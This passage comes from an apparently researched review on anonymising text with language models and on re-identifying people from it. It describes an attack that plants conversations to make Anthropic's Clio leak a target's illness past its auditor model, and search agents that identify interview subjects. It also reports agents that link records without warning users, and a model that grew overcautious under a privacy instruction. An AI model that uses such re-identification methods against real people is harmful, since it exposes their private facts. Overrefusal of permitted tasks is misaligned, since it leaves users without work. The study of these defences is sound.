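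The 65% in the study's abstract comes from Qwen, an open-weight model family for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions. Clio was much safer with Claude, and safer still when it analysed more conversations, because the planted conversations then ended up in the target's cluster less often. At 100,000 conversations, the attacker succeeded against two targets out of 100, and guessing from the symptoms would have been right about half the time in such cases. These results are weak evidence about a system that analyses hundreds of thousands of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for everyone, including unusual people, so even a few disclosures that an attacker can be certain of are a serious breach. The EDPB takes a similar view of anonymity.

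The auditor's results are worse for Clio. Across the four model families that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the attacker confidently extracted an illness from 163 summaries. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 58% a rating of 5. A stronger model in the same role also flagged none. The auditor's explanations mentioned that the summaries contained no names or places and that age and sex are common information.

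The auditor's ratings were often correct on its own scale. Thousands of people may fit a summary about a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer who has trouble breathing. But the scale measures how many people fit a text, while this attacker already knows the person and wants to learn a missing fact. The auditor also cannot detect when one attacker wrote most of the conversations in a cluster. A cluster of 50 conversations may contain only one from a genuine user, in which case the minimum cluster size does not protect that user.

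Some of the weakness comes from how the model describes individual conversations, regardless of any planted ones. When Claude 3 Haiku described the targets' conversations, it kept the illness in 49% of the descriptions, the sex in 53% and the age in 22%. Clio instructs the model to omit personally identifiable information, but its examples are names, locations and contact details.

### Anthropic's answer

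In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot that let outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They saw only cluster summaries and counts, which Anthropic then published.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the attacker that the system should withstand, a version of the UK's "motivated intruder." This attacker has the most capable AI models, everything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, and full knowledge of the method, but has no inside access and works only from what Anthropic publishes.

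Anthropic concluded that an attack using planted conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

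Sampling is probably the strongest of these defences, because an attacker cannot control whether the target's conversation is in the sample. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attack that works on 2% of sampled targets would work on one target in 50,000. Review is a weaker defence. Clio's auditor caught none of the 163 leaks, and Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack whose summaries look harmless to human reviewers. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, this version succeeded about as often as the original.

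Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors received the cluster summaries, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to re-identify users. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the summary had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to have the model keep fewer distinctive phrases in its summaries.

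The audit is reasonable evidence that the published summaries protect people's identities from strangers who read them. It could not test attacks that use planted conversations, because Anthropic had already drawn the samples. Raising the minimum would make planting harder, since an attacker would need more accounts, but Anthropic proposed the increase in response to the software finding.

### Where a group stops protecting its members

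Placing a person in a large group does not hide a fact that is true of everyone in it. A reader who knows that a colleague's conversation is in a cluster about ending a relationship knows what the conversation was about, however large the cluster is. The reader would first have to establish that the colleague is in the cluster, which is easier if the group is small or has distinctive members. Anthropic therefore counts it as a privacy harm if a cluster reveals something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation.

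It sets no fixed number for how many possible people are enough. In its example, narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters much less if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship. Clio's rating of 3, by contrast, means a few thousand people regardless of the topic.

Published counts can also reveal a group that Clio has suppressed. For example, if a cluster contains 100 conversations and the published figures are 70% low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must be in the suppressed high-frustration category. Anthropic considers this a harm only if it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person.

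### Alternatives with a formal guarantee

In *Research highlight*, a blog post about the CLIOPATRA study, privacy consultant Ted Desfontaines argues that people easily convince themselves that layers of improvised protection work better than they do. Cryptographers take a new protocol seriously only if its designers state which attackers it withstands and analyse its security. Desfontaines wants the same standard for systems that claim to preserve privacy. The 2024 paper on Clio did not account for planted conversations.

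Desfontaines concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason weakened in August, when Anthropic published the results of the pilot. Anthropic has since partly met the demand by describing the attackers it considers. It judges that an attack using planted conversations would be difficult, but does not estimate how often one would succeed.

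Differential privacy would limit what an attacker could learn even by planting conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that offers this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it groups conversations into clusters and again when it counts each cluster's members, then skips clusters that seem too small. A model picks up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from the cluster. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from only the most frequent keywords. The guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions, because the model that writes the summary is never given a conversation.

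The summaries lose detail as a result. A cluster that Clio might describe as requests for help with a parent's move into a care home could become a summary built from words like "family", "health" and "housing". Annamalai and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as reporting that Urania covers noticeably fewer topics even with a loose privacy guarantee.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords, which favours the attacker. With the Claude models and an epsilon of 25, 48% of the illnesses the attacker named were right, compared with 100% for Clio. With an epsilon of 50, the figure was 65%, and with Qwen it was 100%. An epsilon of 25 is far too loose for the mathematical guarantee to mean much, but the noise still helped because it sometimes put an unrelated illness into a summary, so the attacker could not trust the answer.

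Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who has many. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) addresses this with DP-SPIN, which can cap each person's total influence, however many texts they wrote. The operator first fixes a list of concepts, using public or separate data. Software measures how much of the collection concerns each concept, adds noise, and releases the largest totals. A model writes the report from these totals, and a checking program rejects any draft that mentions a concept, figure or ranking the totals do not support.

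Because the concepts stay the same, an operator can compare results from month to month, which is difficult when clusters form anew each time. But DP-SPIN cannot discover a topic missing from the list, and Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio largely to find unanticipated uses of Claude. Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, which usually cover a narrower range of subjects than chatbot conversations.

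## Tests of models as judges of identifiability

After removing the names from a text, an editor could ask a model whether the text still points to someone. Anthropic uses a model this way in Clio. The model needs information about populations to estimate how many people fit a description, and information about individuals to recognise the person or judge that a search would find them. A model could work out that only one veterinary nurse in Norway fits the whole description without being able to identify her.

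### Counting the people who fit

In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) describe BRANCH, a method in which a model estimates k, the number of people worldwide who fit a text. Their running example is a post by a mother who works in tech, has no landlord, and lives in a town they call Townsbridge.

The model starts by listing the details and keeping those whose frequency it can reasonably estimate. It then puts them in an order that makes each share easy to find. Statisticians often publish the share of tech workers who are women but seldom the share of women who work in tech, so the occupation comes before the sex. For each detail, the model next decides which of the earlier details affect it. In the example, being a mother depends on the town and the job, while having no landlord depends only on the town. The model turns each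 share into a question and splits it if necessary. For example, the residents without a landlord are those who own their home plus those who live with their parents. It answers the questions from memory, and where it is unsure it drops a condition and answers a simpler question. Finally, a short program multiplies the answers:

k = residents of Townsbridge × P(tech | town) × P(mother | tech, town) × P(no landlord | town)

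Suppose the town has 100,000 residents, 5% of them work in tech, 15% of the tech workers are mothers, and 60% of residents own their homes. With these invented figures, k is 450. The calculation assumes that home ownership is independent of the other traits. Mothers with tech jobs may own their homes more often than other residents, in which case 60% is too low and so is k.

Zheng and colleagues compared BRANCH with simply asking a model to reason step by step. They collected 220 documents, mostly Reddit posts and some conversations with chatbots, and tested on 106 of the real ones. Annotators worked out reference values by hand from online statistics. To check this method, the researchers had the annotators estimate the sizes of 100 groups of known size, such as the government workers in a city. The estimates were off by 22% on average, about the same as the census's own margin of error.

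| Method | Model | Estimates within a factor of five | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after a few examples | GPT-4o | 42.2% | 15-fold |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4o | 55.2% | 8-fold |
| Step-by-step reasoning | o3-mini | 59.1% | 7-fold |
| BRANCH | Llama 3.1 70B | 51.7% | 11-fold |
| BRANCH | GPT-4o | 67.0% | 4-fold |
| BRANCH | o3-mini | 72.6% | 4-fold |

Overestimating how many people fit a text does more damage than underestimating it, because a high estimate may persuade an editor to publish. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and o3-mini badly understated the risk in 28.5% of cases. In one of them, o3-mini estimated that 2,500,000 people fitted a text when only one did. With BRANCH, the figure was 12.2%, and the errors were smaller.

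Many of the errors in step-by-step reasoning came from treating details as independent. For a writer who was autistic and had social anxiety, o3-mini used the 10% rate of social anxiety in the general population, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%. Another text contained the name of a company that was the only one of its kind. The model assumed that one person in 10,000 would use that name and arrived at an estimate of 250 people.

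BRANCH helped most with detailed texts. When a document contained fewer than four personal details, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the correct value in 67% of cases, compared with 61% for step-by-step reasoning. With four or more details, BRANCH improved to 72% and step-by-step reasoning fell to 54%. A summary of an hour's interview will usually contain more than four details.

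Running the method several times also helps show which estimates are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate each Reddit post in the test five times with BRANCH. The average of the five answers was within a factor of five of the true value in 86% of cases when the answers were close together, but in only 49% when they were scattered. An editor could reasonably disregard the scattered estimates.

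However, the models received the details that annotators had marked, so the scores measure how well they count people, not how well they find the details that matter in a text. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026), which describes a simpler version of BRANCH built in August, gives some idea of that second ability. GPT-5-mini found 79% of the details that annotators had marked in 50 synthetic texts. If the model overlooks one detail that one person in a hundred shares, its estimate of k is a hundred times too high, far more than the factor of five that the BRANCH test allowed.

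Li and colleagues used their estimator in a tool that rewrites a user's question before passing it to a more powerful chatbot run by someone else. GPT-5-mini supplies the population figures. When it lacks the information to make an estimate, it uses 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. This is risky because a detail that statistics don't cover, such as a cannery fire, could give a text the best possible score.

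They checked only that the estimates fell as the number of personal identifiers in a question rose. The correlation was −0.40, but they point out that the method would produce a negative correlation by construction. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the estimates against real population statistics.

One of their results suggests this matters. After they tuned the tool with a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of private details that survived the rewriting rose from 35% to 67%, but the anonymity score fell only from 94 to 89 out of 100. On their logarithmic scale, 89 corresponds to almost 50 million people. That is hard to believe for questions that still contained two-thirds of their private details. The score is an average, so some questions may have scored much lower, but an editor relying on it would have noticed almost no change.

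### Recognising the person

A model can also judge how identifiable a text is by trying to name the subject and rating its own confidence. The attackers in AgentDoxx did this. When the six strongest configurations with search named someone with high or very high confidence, they were right at least 89% of the time. If a model confidently names the subject, that is a good reason not to publish the text.

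A model's lack of confidence is much weaker evidence that a text is safe. Depending on the configuration, the confident guesses included between 17% and 92% of the correct ones. Even if Wen and Li had used the best of these configurations as a judge and trusted its confidence labels, they would have missed about one in twelve of the people it had named correctly. A single model also misses people whom other models identify.

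Confidence labels do not mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as high and 97% of the time when it rated it as very high. Without web search, Kimi K3 gave confident answers for 12% of the interviews instead of 39%, and more than 93% of those answers were still right, while the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's very confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. An editor would have to test each model on texts with known subjects before relying on its labels, and again after changing its settings.

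Confidence also seems to be less reliable on real interviews. Wen and Li ran an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released. It gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but 60 of those answers identified the published dataset instead of a person, and three identified a business. After another run on the 60, the agent had named someone for 72 interviews. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times and kept only the names that came back in at least three runs, which left 42. A separate search added one more, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4% of the collection.

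Nobody outside Anthropic can check those 43 names, and an agent can make the same mistake four times. But about 40% of the names it first offered with confidence failed even this consistency test. The subjects of AgentDoxx all had web pages, whereas many of Anthropic's interviewees probably have little online that matches what they said. Precision falls when most of the subjects cannot be found, as in the attacks on online accounts.

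An editor usually knows who the subject is, so a simpler check is to ask a model how well it knows that person. In the authorship experiments of Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories whose authors it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of the texts whose authors it said it did not know at all. The check gives an editor some indication of the risk that a model will identify a well-known subject from memory, but it doesn't cover search, which can find people the model has never come across.

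*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* found that agents sometimes link a person's records without being asked. Its benchmark, InferLink, pairs an anonymous table with a table of identified people. It scored whether agents made the link and finished the task, but not whether they warned the user that the anonymous table was identifiable. An agent that makes the link without warning the user is not useful as a judge of identifiability, even though it evidently had enough information to give the warning.

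The same research included a small test on ordinary prose. The researchers selected 30 conversations that raised privacy concerns from a set of ChatGPT logs and masked the names, e-mail addresses and file paths. An agent with web search identified one person by name. The logs came from a group of at most twelve possible users, so the researchers could confirm the name was right. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates.

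### Instructions not to identify anyone

Developers can tell a model to protect privacy. Wen and Li added such an instruction to the attackers' settings and ran the attackers again on the 143 interviews used to test edits. Mean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of the edits to the text caused.

The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at a high reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to zero, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 90% to 2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of the subjects. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with the instruction (48%) than without it (43%), probably by chance.

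The attackers also often disclosed identifying information without giving a name. They gave no name in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 58% of these they still described distinguishing details, such as the subject's job, institution and field of research, which a reader could put into a search engine. In 37%, the subject's name had already appeared in the search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but it had retrieved the subject's name for 62% of the interviews. In one attempt, an agent put the subject's real name into two of its eight searches and then returned an empty list, so the company running the search engine would have received the name even though the user did not.

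*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* reports a similar test on InferLink, with scores for how well the agents completed the task. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after the researchers added a privacy instruction.

| Request | Model | Records linked | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
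| | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find one particular person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction worked well here, though Claude 4.5 became so cautious about requests for a particular person that its task score fell by more than half. However, the researchers counted a link only if the agent identified the person during the conversation, and Wen and Li's results suggest that some agents may have made the link without stating it.

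This creates a problem for editors who use a model as a judge. If they ask who a text is about and the model doesn't give a name, it may have failed to identify anyone, or it may have identified the person and withheld the name as instructed. Stronger safeguards against attackers would make such a response even harder to interpret.

### How model and human ratings compare

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, had 677 people and 13 models rate the privacy of 250 texts, including e-mails, reviews and medical questions, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement among the people was only 0.39, so there was no single human opinion for a model to match.

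The larger models matched the average human rating of each text much better than that. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72 for Mistral Large 3 on the same texts. A small model trained on Mistral's ratings, which a hospital or company could run on its own computers, scored 0.74. These figures overstate how well the models agree with any one person, because averaging removes the quirks that make individuals disagree. Compared with one person at a time, the two models scored 0.50 and 0.51, slightly below the 0.54 between pairs of people.

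Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, averaging 2.6 against 2.4. However, the models' average includes some very small models, one of which gave a mean rating of 3.6. Five of the seven commercial models gave lower ratings than people, so an editor should not count on a strong model to be more cautious than people.

A bigger difficulty is that the scale combines how sensitive a text is with how easily a reader could identify someone from it. A post about depression that any of a million people could have written may score 4, while a dull description that fits only one person may score 2. Participants handled this differently. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless", while others went by the topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be.

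Loiseau and colleagues unintentionally showed that such ratings can be a poor measure of identifiability. They had their small model rate judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark before and after masking. The unedited judgments averaged 3.25, and the model rated a quarter of them harmless, although judgments of the European Court of Human Rights normally name the applicant. The average fell to 2.91 with only the direct identifiers masked, 3.02 with only the quasi-identifiers masked, and 1.39 with both masked. Blanking out 30% of the words at random instead raised it to 3.56. Deleting words cannot make a person easier to identify, so something else must have raised the ratings. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that the random gaps made the text less coherent.

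People are also unreliable judges of identifiability. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short synthetic texts and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth, a language model could infer from each. Participants did little better than chance. Their rewrites stopped a model from inferring a given attribute in 28% of cases, less often than ChatGPT's did. Because people are poor at judging even what a model could infer, a model's good agreement with human ratings shows that it shares their sense of what is private, but not that it can tell which texts an attacker could trace.

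### When a model checks a disguise

Someone who asks a model to disguise a story about a friend will probably also ask it whether the friend is now unrecognisable. No one seems to have published a test of whether the model's answer is accurate. In such a test, a model would disguise a true story and rate the result, and researchers would then check whether people who know the subject recognise them.

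The closest test is in *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026), which had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rewrite 90 psychiatric case histories from a published teaching collection. In the simpler of two versions, the model changed the patient's background, places, relationships and distinctive life events while preserving the diagnosis. It then criticised its own draft and removed any remaining identifying details. In the other version, called Anonpsy, software broke each history into a network of symptoms, events and treatments and changed the personal details in it. The model then wrote a new history from the altered network.

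Five psychiatrists each read ten of the original histories and then both rewritten versions of each. They rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a particular person. The simpler version averaged 2.80 and Anonpsy 1.54. At least half of the ratings for the simpler version were 3 or higher even though the model had already checked its own work, so its check was evidently too lenient by the psychiatrists' standards.

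Lim and Kim also had GPT-5 play the insider for all 90 cases. Like the psychiatrists, it gave the simpler version the higher risk ratings. This is some evidence that one model can tell a better disguise from a worse one made by another model. It is weaker evidence about the level of risk, because nobody tried to identify a patient. The psychiatrists had also just read the originals, so they were judging how much each version reminded them of those.

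A model is in the same position when it checks a disguise in the conversation where it wrote it, since the original is still in its context. This could make it too strict, if it notices resemblances that only someone with both texts could see, or too lenient, if it counts the details it changed and overlooks those it never thought of as identifying. Two of the psychiatrists gave even the Anonpsy version of one case a 3 because the patient had Lyme disease. They explained that clinicians tend to remember such a case by its rare diagnosis, which the method had deliberately kept.

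### What the text does not contain

Whether readers will recognise a subject depends partly on information that is not in the text, most importantly what acquaintances know, and a better model could not extract that information from the text. Zheng and colleagues explain that k = 1 in their work means that someone who knows about the event in a post, and knows a person who fits the other details, could identify the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

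A large k does not stop acquaintances from recognising the subject. Suppose a description fits one person in 50,000, or about 160,000 people worldwide. A reader who knows the subject lives in a particular village of 500 people has only 499 others to rule out. If the details are no more common there than elsewhere, there is a 99% chance that none of the others fits. An editor could tell the model about such a setting and ask for k within it, but neither would know everything the neighbours remember, such as a joke about the gulls that the nurse has been making for years.

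The number of people a text could describe also depends on what the attacker wants. Clio's auditor passed summaries that leaked an illness. It did so because thousands of people fitted them, even though the attacker already knew whose illness it was.

Changing details to disguise someone makes k harder to interpret. If an editor changes the cannery to a sawmill, a model that reads only the new text will count veterinary nurses who used to work in a sawmill, which excludes the subject. An attacker who allows for one or two wrong details would still consider her. A useful estimate, which BRANCH does not attempt, would have to count the people who fit most of the description, and someone who knows the truth would have to check that the remaining true details do not single her out.

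A model also cannot account for what others will later publish about the subject, or for how attackers will improve. On the unedited versions of the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from April 2025, identified 42% of the subjects with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. An editor who checked the interviews with the older model would have cleared more than half of them, and fifteen months later the newer model could identify nearly all of their subjects.

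## Experiments with rewriting instead of deletion

Instead of deleting the passages that reveal who a subject is, an editor can have a language model reword them. For example, "the cannery" can become "her old workplace", and the text still reads normally. The hard part is finding those passages. Models are good at inferring facts about people from text, so several research teams have used one model's inferences to choose what another model rewrites.

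### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, call this approach adversarial anonymisation. One model reads a text and tries to infer eight attributes of its writer: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. A second model receives the guesses and the reasoning behind them, and removes or generalises the passages that led to them. The first model then repeats the task on the new version without seeing the earlier ones. The process ends when it can infer nothing more, or after a set number of rounds.

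The guesses can reveal clues that name masking misses. In one example, somebody writes about walking to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment doesn't name a place, but the nickname comes from the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. It inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure software had masked them. After three rounds of the loop, also run on GPT-4, the attacker's accuracy was 45.3%, and after five rounds it was 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments five times without seeing any guesses, the attacker's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher. Readers judged 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones.

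The loop hid precise details better than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker inferred the right city in 1.3% of cases, but still inferred the right country in 46%. This is a sensible priority, because knowing someone's country narrows the search much less than knowing their city. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, the attacker assumed that someone discussing lipstick was a woman. But these tests measured whether an attacker could infer attributes, not whether it could find a name.

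### What the loop should look for

The loop protects only the kinds of detail on its list, so it works much less well when the list is incomplete, as the RAT-Bench tests showed. When Krčo and colleagues gave it Presidio's general-purpose list, the attacker still re-identified 56% of subjects from texts with the details in standard form and 84% from texts with unusual forms. Adding ten unnecessary items to a complete list did little harm, raising the re-identification rate on the standard texts from 2% to 8%. A longer list is therefore the safer choice for an editor who is unsure what to include.

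A longer list also means more rewriting, which can remove what readers need. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) therefore adds a second judge. Its method, RUPTA, first rewrites a text until the right answer is no longer among the attacker's top guesses, which an editor can check because the editor knows who the subject is. It then makes the text more useful for a particular task, here classifying people by occupation, without giving up the privacy already gained.

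On biographies of celebrities, RUPTA protected people no better than the original loop. GPT-4 still identified the subjects of about 53% of the texts after either method, probably because it already had a great deal of information about them. But a classifier correctly identified the occupation in 96% of RUPTA's versions and 92% of the loop's. On Reddit comments the gap was wider, with 36% for RUPTA and 21% for the loop, although the classifier was correct on only 58% of the original comments.

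Hospitals and research groups often cannot send raw text to an outside company, so they need a method that runs on their own computers. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Twice before You Leap* that small models ruin texts when they run the guess-and-rewrite loop, because the guessing model invents clues and the rewriting model removes them. The researchers added a third role, an arbitrator, which discards guesses that the text does not support. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the usefulness score on one set of synthetic Reddit conversations from 0.73 to 0.88 out of 1, while the attacker's success rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. On posts about health, both privacy and usefulness improved. Human annotators found that the arbitrator wrongly dismissed about 5% of the real clues with Llama and 14% with Qwen, another small model.

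A rewriter can also insert false details, which halved the attackers' average accuracy in AgentDoxx. Duan and colleagues tested one such method, IncogniText, on the same conversations. It lowered the attacker's success rate to 12.3%, but about 65% of its texts contained information with no basis in the original.

### How AURA works

AURA makes a new list for each text. Li, Wen and Li designed it to withstand search agents (*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, 2026), whereas the methods above assume an attacker without web access.

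AURA first attacks the original transcript, using a search agent that tries to identify the speaker and reports which details matched its candidates. Another model groups these details into broad categories, such as research area, software or type of employer, and adds the categories to the eight attributes in the original loop. A model also records what a researcher would want to keep, including opinions, habits and anecdotes.

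Next, AURA runs the guess-and-rewrite loop with the longer list for up to five rounds. It compares the result with the original transcript and masks every passage the loop changed. A model then drafts four sets of replacements for the masked passages, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. It can see the original passages, but has instructions not to copy them or restore anything that a search could match.

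Finally, models score the four versions. One model checks whether each version is still too specific about the speaker's occupation, expertise, use of AI, region or stage of life. Naming the supermarket chain where someone teaches cooking would be too specific, for example, while "works in a service industry" would be too vague. AURA rejects versions that are too specific on more than two of the five points, unless all four versions are. It then chooses the remaining version that leaks least when a model repeats the guessing, and uses lost information only to break ties.

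The search agent runs only once, at the start, because searching in every round would cost too much. AURA therefore chooses the final version without testing whether a search agent could still identify the speaker.

### Results on 53 interviews

Li and colleagues tested AURA on transcripts from the 1,250 interviews Anthropic released. They first attacked the whole collection and kept the 53 transcripts for which the agent had found a particular person, or a small group such as a paper's coauthors, and experts had checked the match. They then rewrote these transcripts with each method and had three models with web search attack the new versions.

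To measure usefulness, they listed facts about who each speaker was, such as "health services researcher", and facts about how the speaker used AI, such as delegating only tasks that are quick to check. They then paired each fact of the first type with each of the second, because researchers often want to know which kinds of people hold which views. A pair counted as preserved only if a model could recover both facts from the rewritten transcript.

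| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 (of 53) | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| The loop of Staab and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the loop's eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
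| AURA with a list for each text (three versions) | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–2 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, epsilon 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, epsilon 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |

The longer list accounts for most of AURA's extra protection. When AURA and the original loop both ran on GPT-4.1 with the same eight attributes, the three attackers made 32 and 33 identifications in total. AURA's main advantage in that comparison was that it kept more information, by 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 12.7), because it changed only the masked passages, while the loop often rewrote whole sentences.

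Most of the facts AURA removed were about who the speakers were. The three versions with a list for each text kept 70% to 75% of those facts, but 96% to 98% of the facts about how people used AI. The rewritten texts are therefore much better suited to studying attitudes to AI than to studying how those attitudes differ between professions.

The detailed prompt protected people less than the minimal one, which asked the model only to prevent re-identification and keep the insights. Its results were close to those of name masking. Li and colleagues attribute this to the usual trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The detailed prompt asked for small, local changes and listed what to preserve, so the model also preserved more clues. Careful instructions about preserving meaning may therefore make a text easier to trace than a brief request would.

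The minimal prompt also produced false information most often. Li and colleagues asked readers to check the rewritten passages for it, and the readers found it in 13% of AURA's passages, 19% of the original loop's, 31% of those from the detailed prompt and half of those from the minimal prompt. The last three figures come from only 16 passages each, but they suggest that the minimal prompt may have protected people partly by accidentally introducing false details.

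### One sentence at three levels

The example of the nurse in northern Norway can show why no setting suits every purpose. Suppose her transcript contains the first sentence below, and readers know that the study took place in Norway. The estimates of k use invented figures: northern Norway has 200 veterinary nurses, 10,000 people in the country work with animals, one in fifty people in each of these groups used to work in a factory, and 150,000 Norwegians have changed careers after many years in one job.

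| Version | Sentence | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I retrained as a veterinary nurse in northern Norway after the cannery where I'd worked for nineteen years burned down." | 1 |
| Slightly general | "I retrained as a veterinary nurse in northern Norway after years in a factory." | 4 |
| More general | "I retrained to work with animals after years in a factory." | 200 |
| Very general | "I changed careers after many years in one job." | 150,000 |

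The slightly general version would still help someone studying work in the region, but its k is just below the common minimum of five. The more general version is much safer and still describes a move from industry to caring for animals. The very general version would be enough for a study of how people feel about changing careers, but useless for a study of what happens to factory workers.

The sentence is also only one part of the transcript. If one Norwegian in 20,000 looks after a sibling with Huntington's disease, adding that detail to the more general version reduces the expected number of matches from 200 to 0.01, so the nurse is almost certainly the only match. Editors therefore have to choose the level of generality for the whole text. AURA compares whole versions, but it scores how much they leak and does not estimate k.

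### What differential privacy costs

The differentially private method in the comparison, DP-MLM, uses a language model to replace words at random. With an epsilon of 10, nobody could identify the speakers, but the listed information was also unrecoverable. With an epsilon of 100, the attackers did about as well as they had against the original loop, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which performed poorly on garbled text. Yet the rewritten transcripts kept less information than the loop's.

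The strictest setting protected speakers by ruining the text. Even at that setting, they had almost no formal guarantee, because DP-MLM's epsilon covers only one word or part of a word, and *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) confirms that the guarantee for a whole sentence is much looser.

Some researchers try to keep the text readable by adding noise only to quasi-identifiers. *DP-IPI* (2026) describes software that finds these details in de-identified clinical notes and randomly rewrites them. In tests on several medical prediction tasks, the resulting notes were about as useful as the notes before rewriting, and significantly more useful than notes rewritten in full. But the software can't protect a detail it fails to find, so this method depends on detection just as name masking does.

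### Phrases that a search can find

A text can also be traced through its wording. Someone with access to a hospital's files could search them for an unusual phrase from a de-identified note and find the original, with the patient's name on it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, by Lison and Anderson (2025), presents a defence against this. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the whole collection of originals.

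Their software builds an index of every sequence of up to eight words in the collection. It then looks for phrases in the de-identified text that occur in only one original document, and for combinations of up to three phrases that occur together in only one. A small language model rewrites just those phrases, and the process repeats until none remain or the model can't find a suitable replacement. Such phrases are common. In an index of 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 93% of the eight-word sequences appeared in a single judgment.

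Lison and Anderson tested the method on 252 judgments and 250 Wikipedia biographies in which Presidio had masked the names. It removed about 99.8% of the phrases that could link a text to its original. When the same model rewrote whole texts without a list of phrases, it left 60% of these linking phrases in the judgments and 49% in the biographies. Ordinary paraphrasing is therefore a poor defence against phrase search, as Reagle's searches for reworded Reddit quotations also suggest. Removing only single rare phrases was not enough either, since it left 43% of the linking phrases and combinations in the judgments.

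Because the rewritten texts still meant much the same as the originals, they were open to a different attack. When Lison and Anderson compared embeddings, the correct original ranked first in the vast majority of cases. Further rewriting hardly changed this. An editor would have to delete about half the words in the judgments to prevent such matches.

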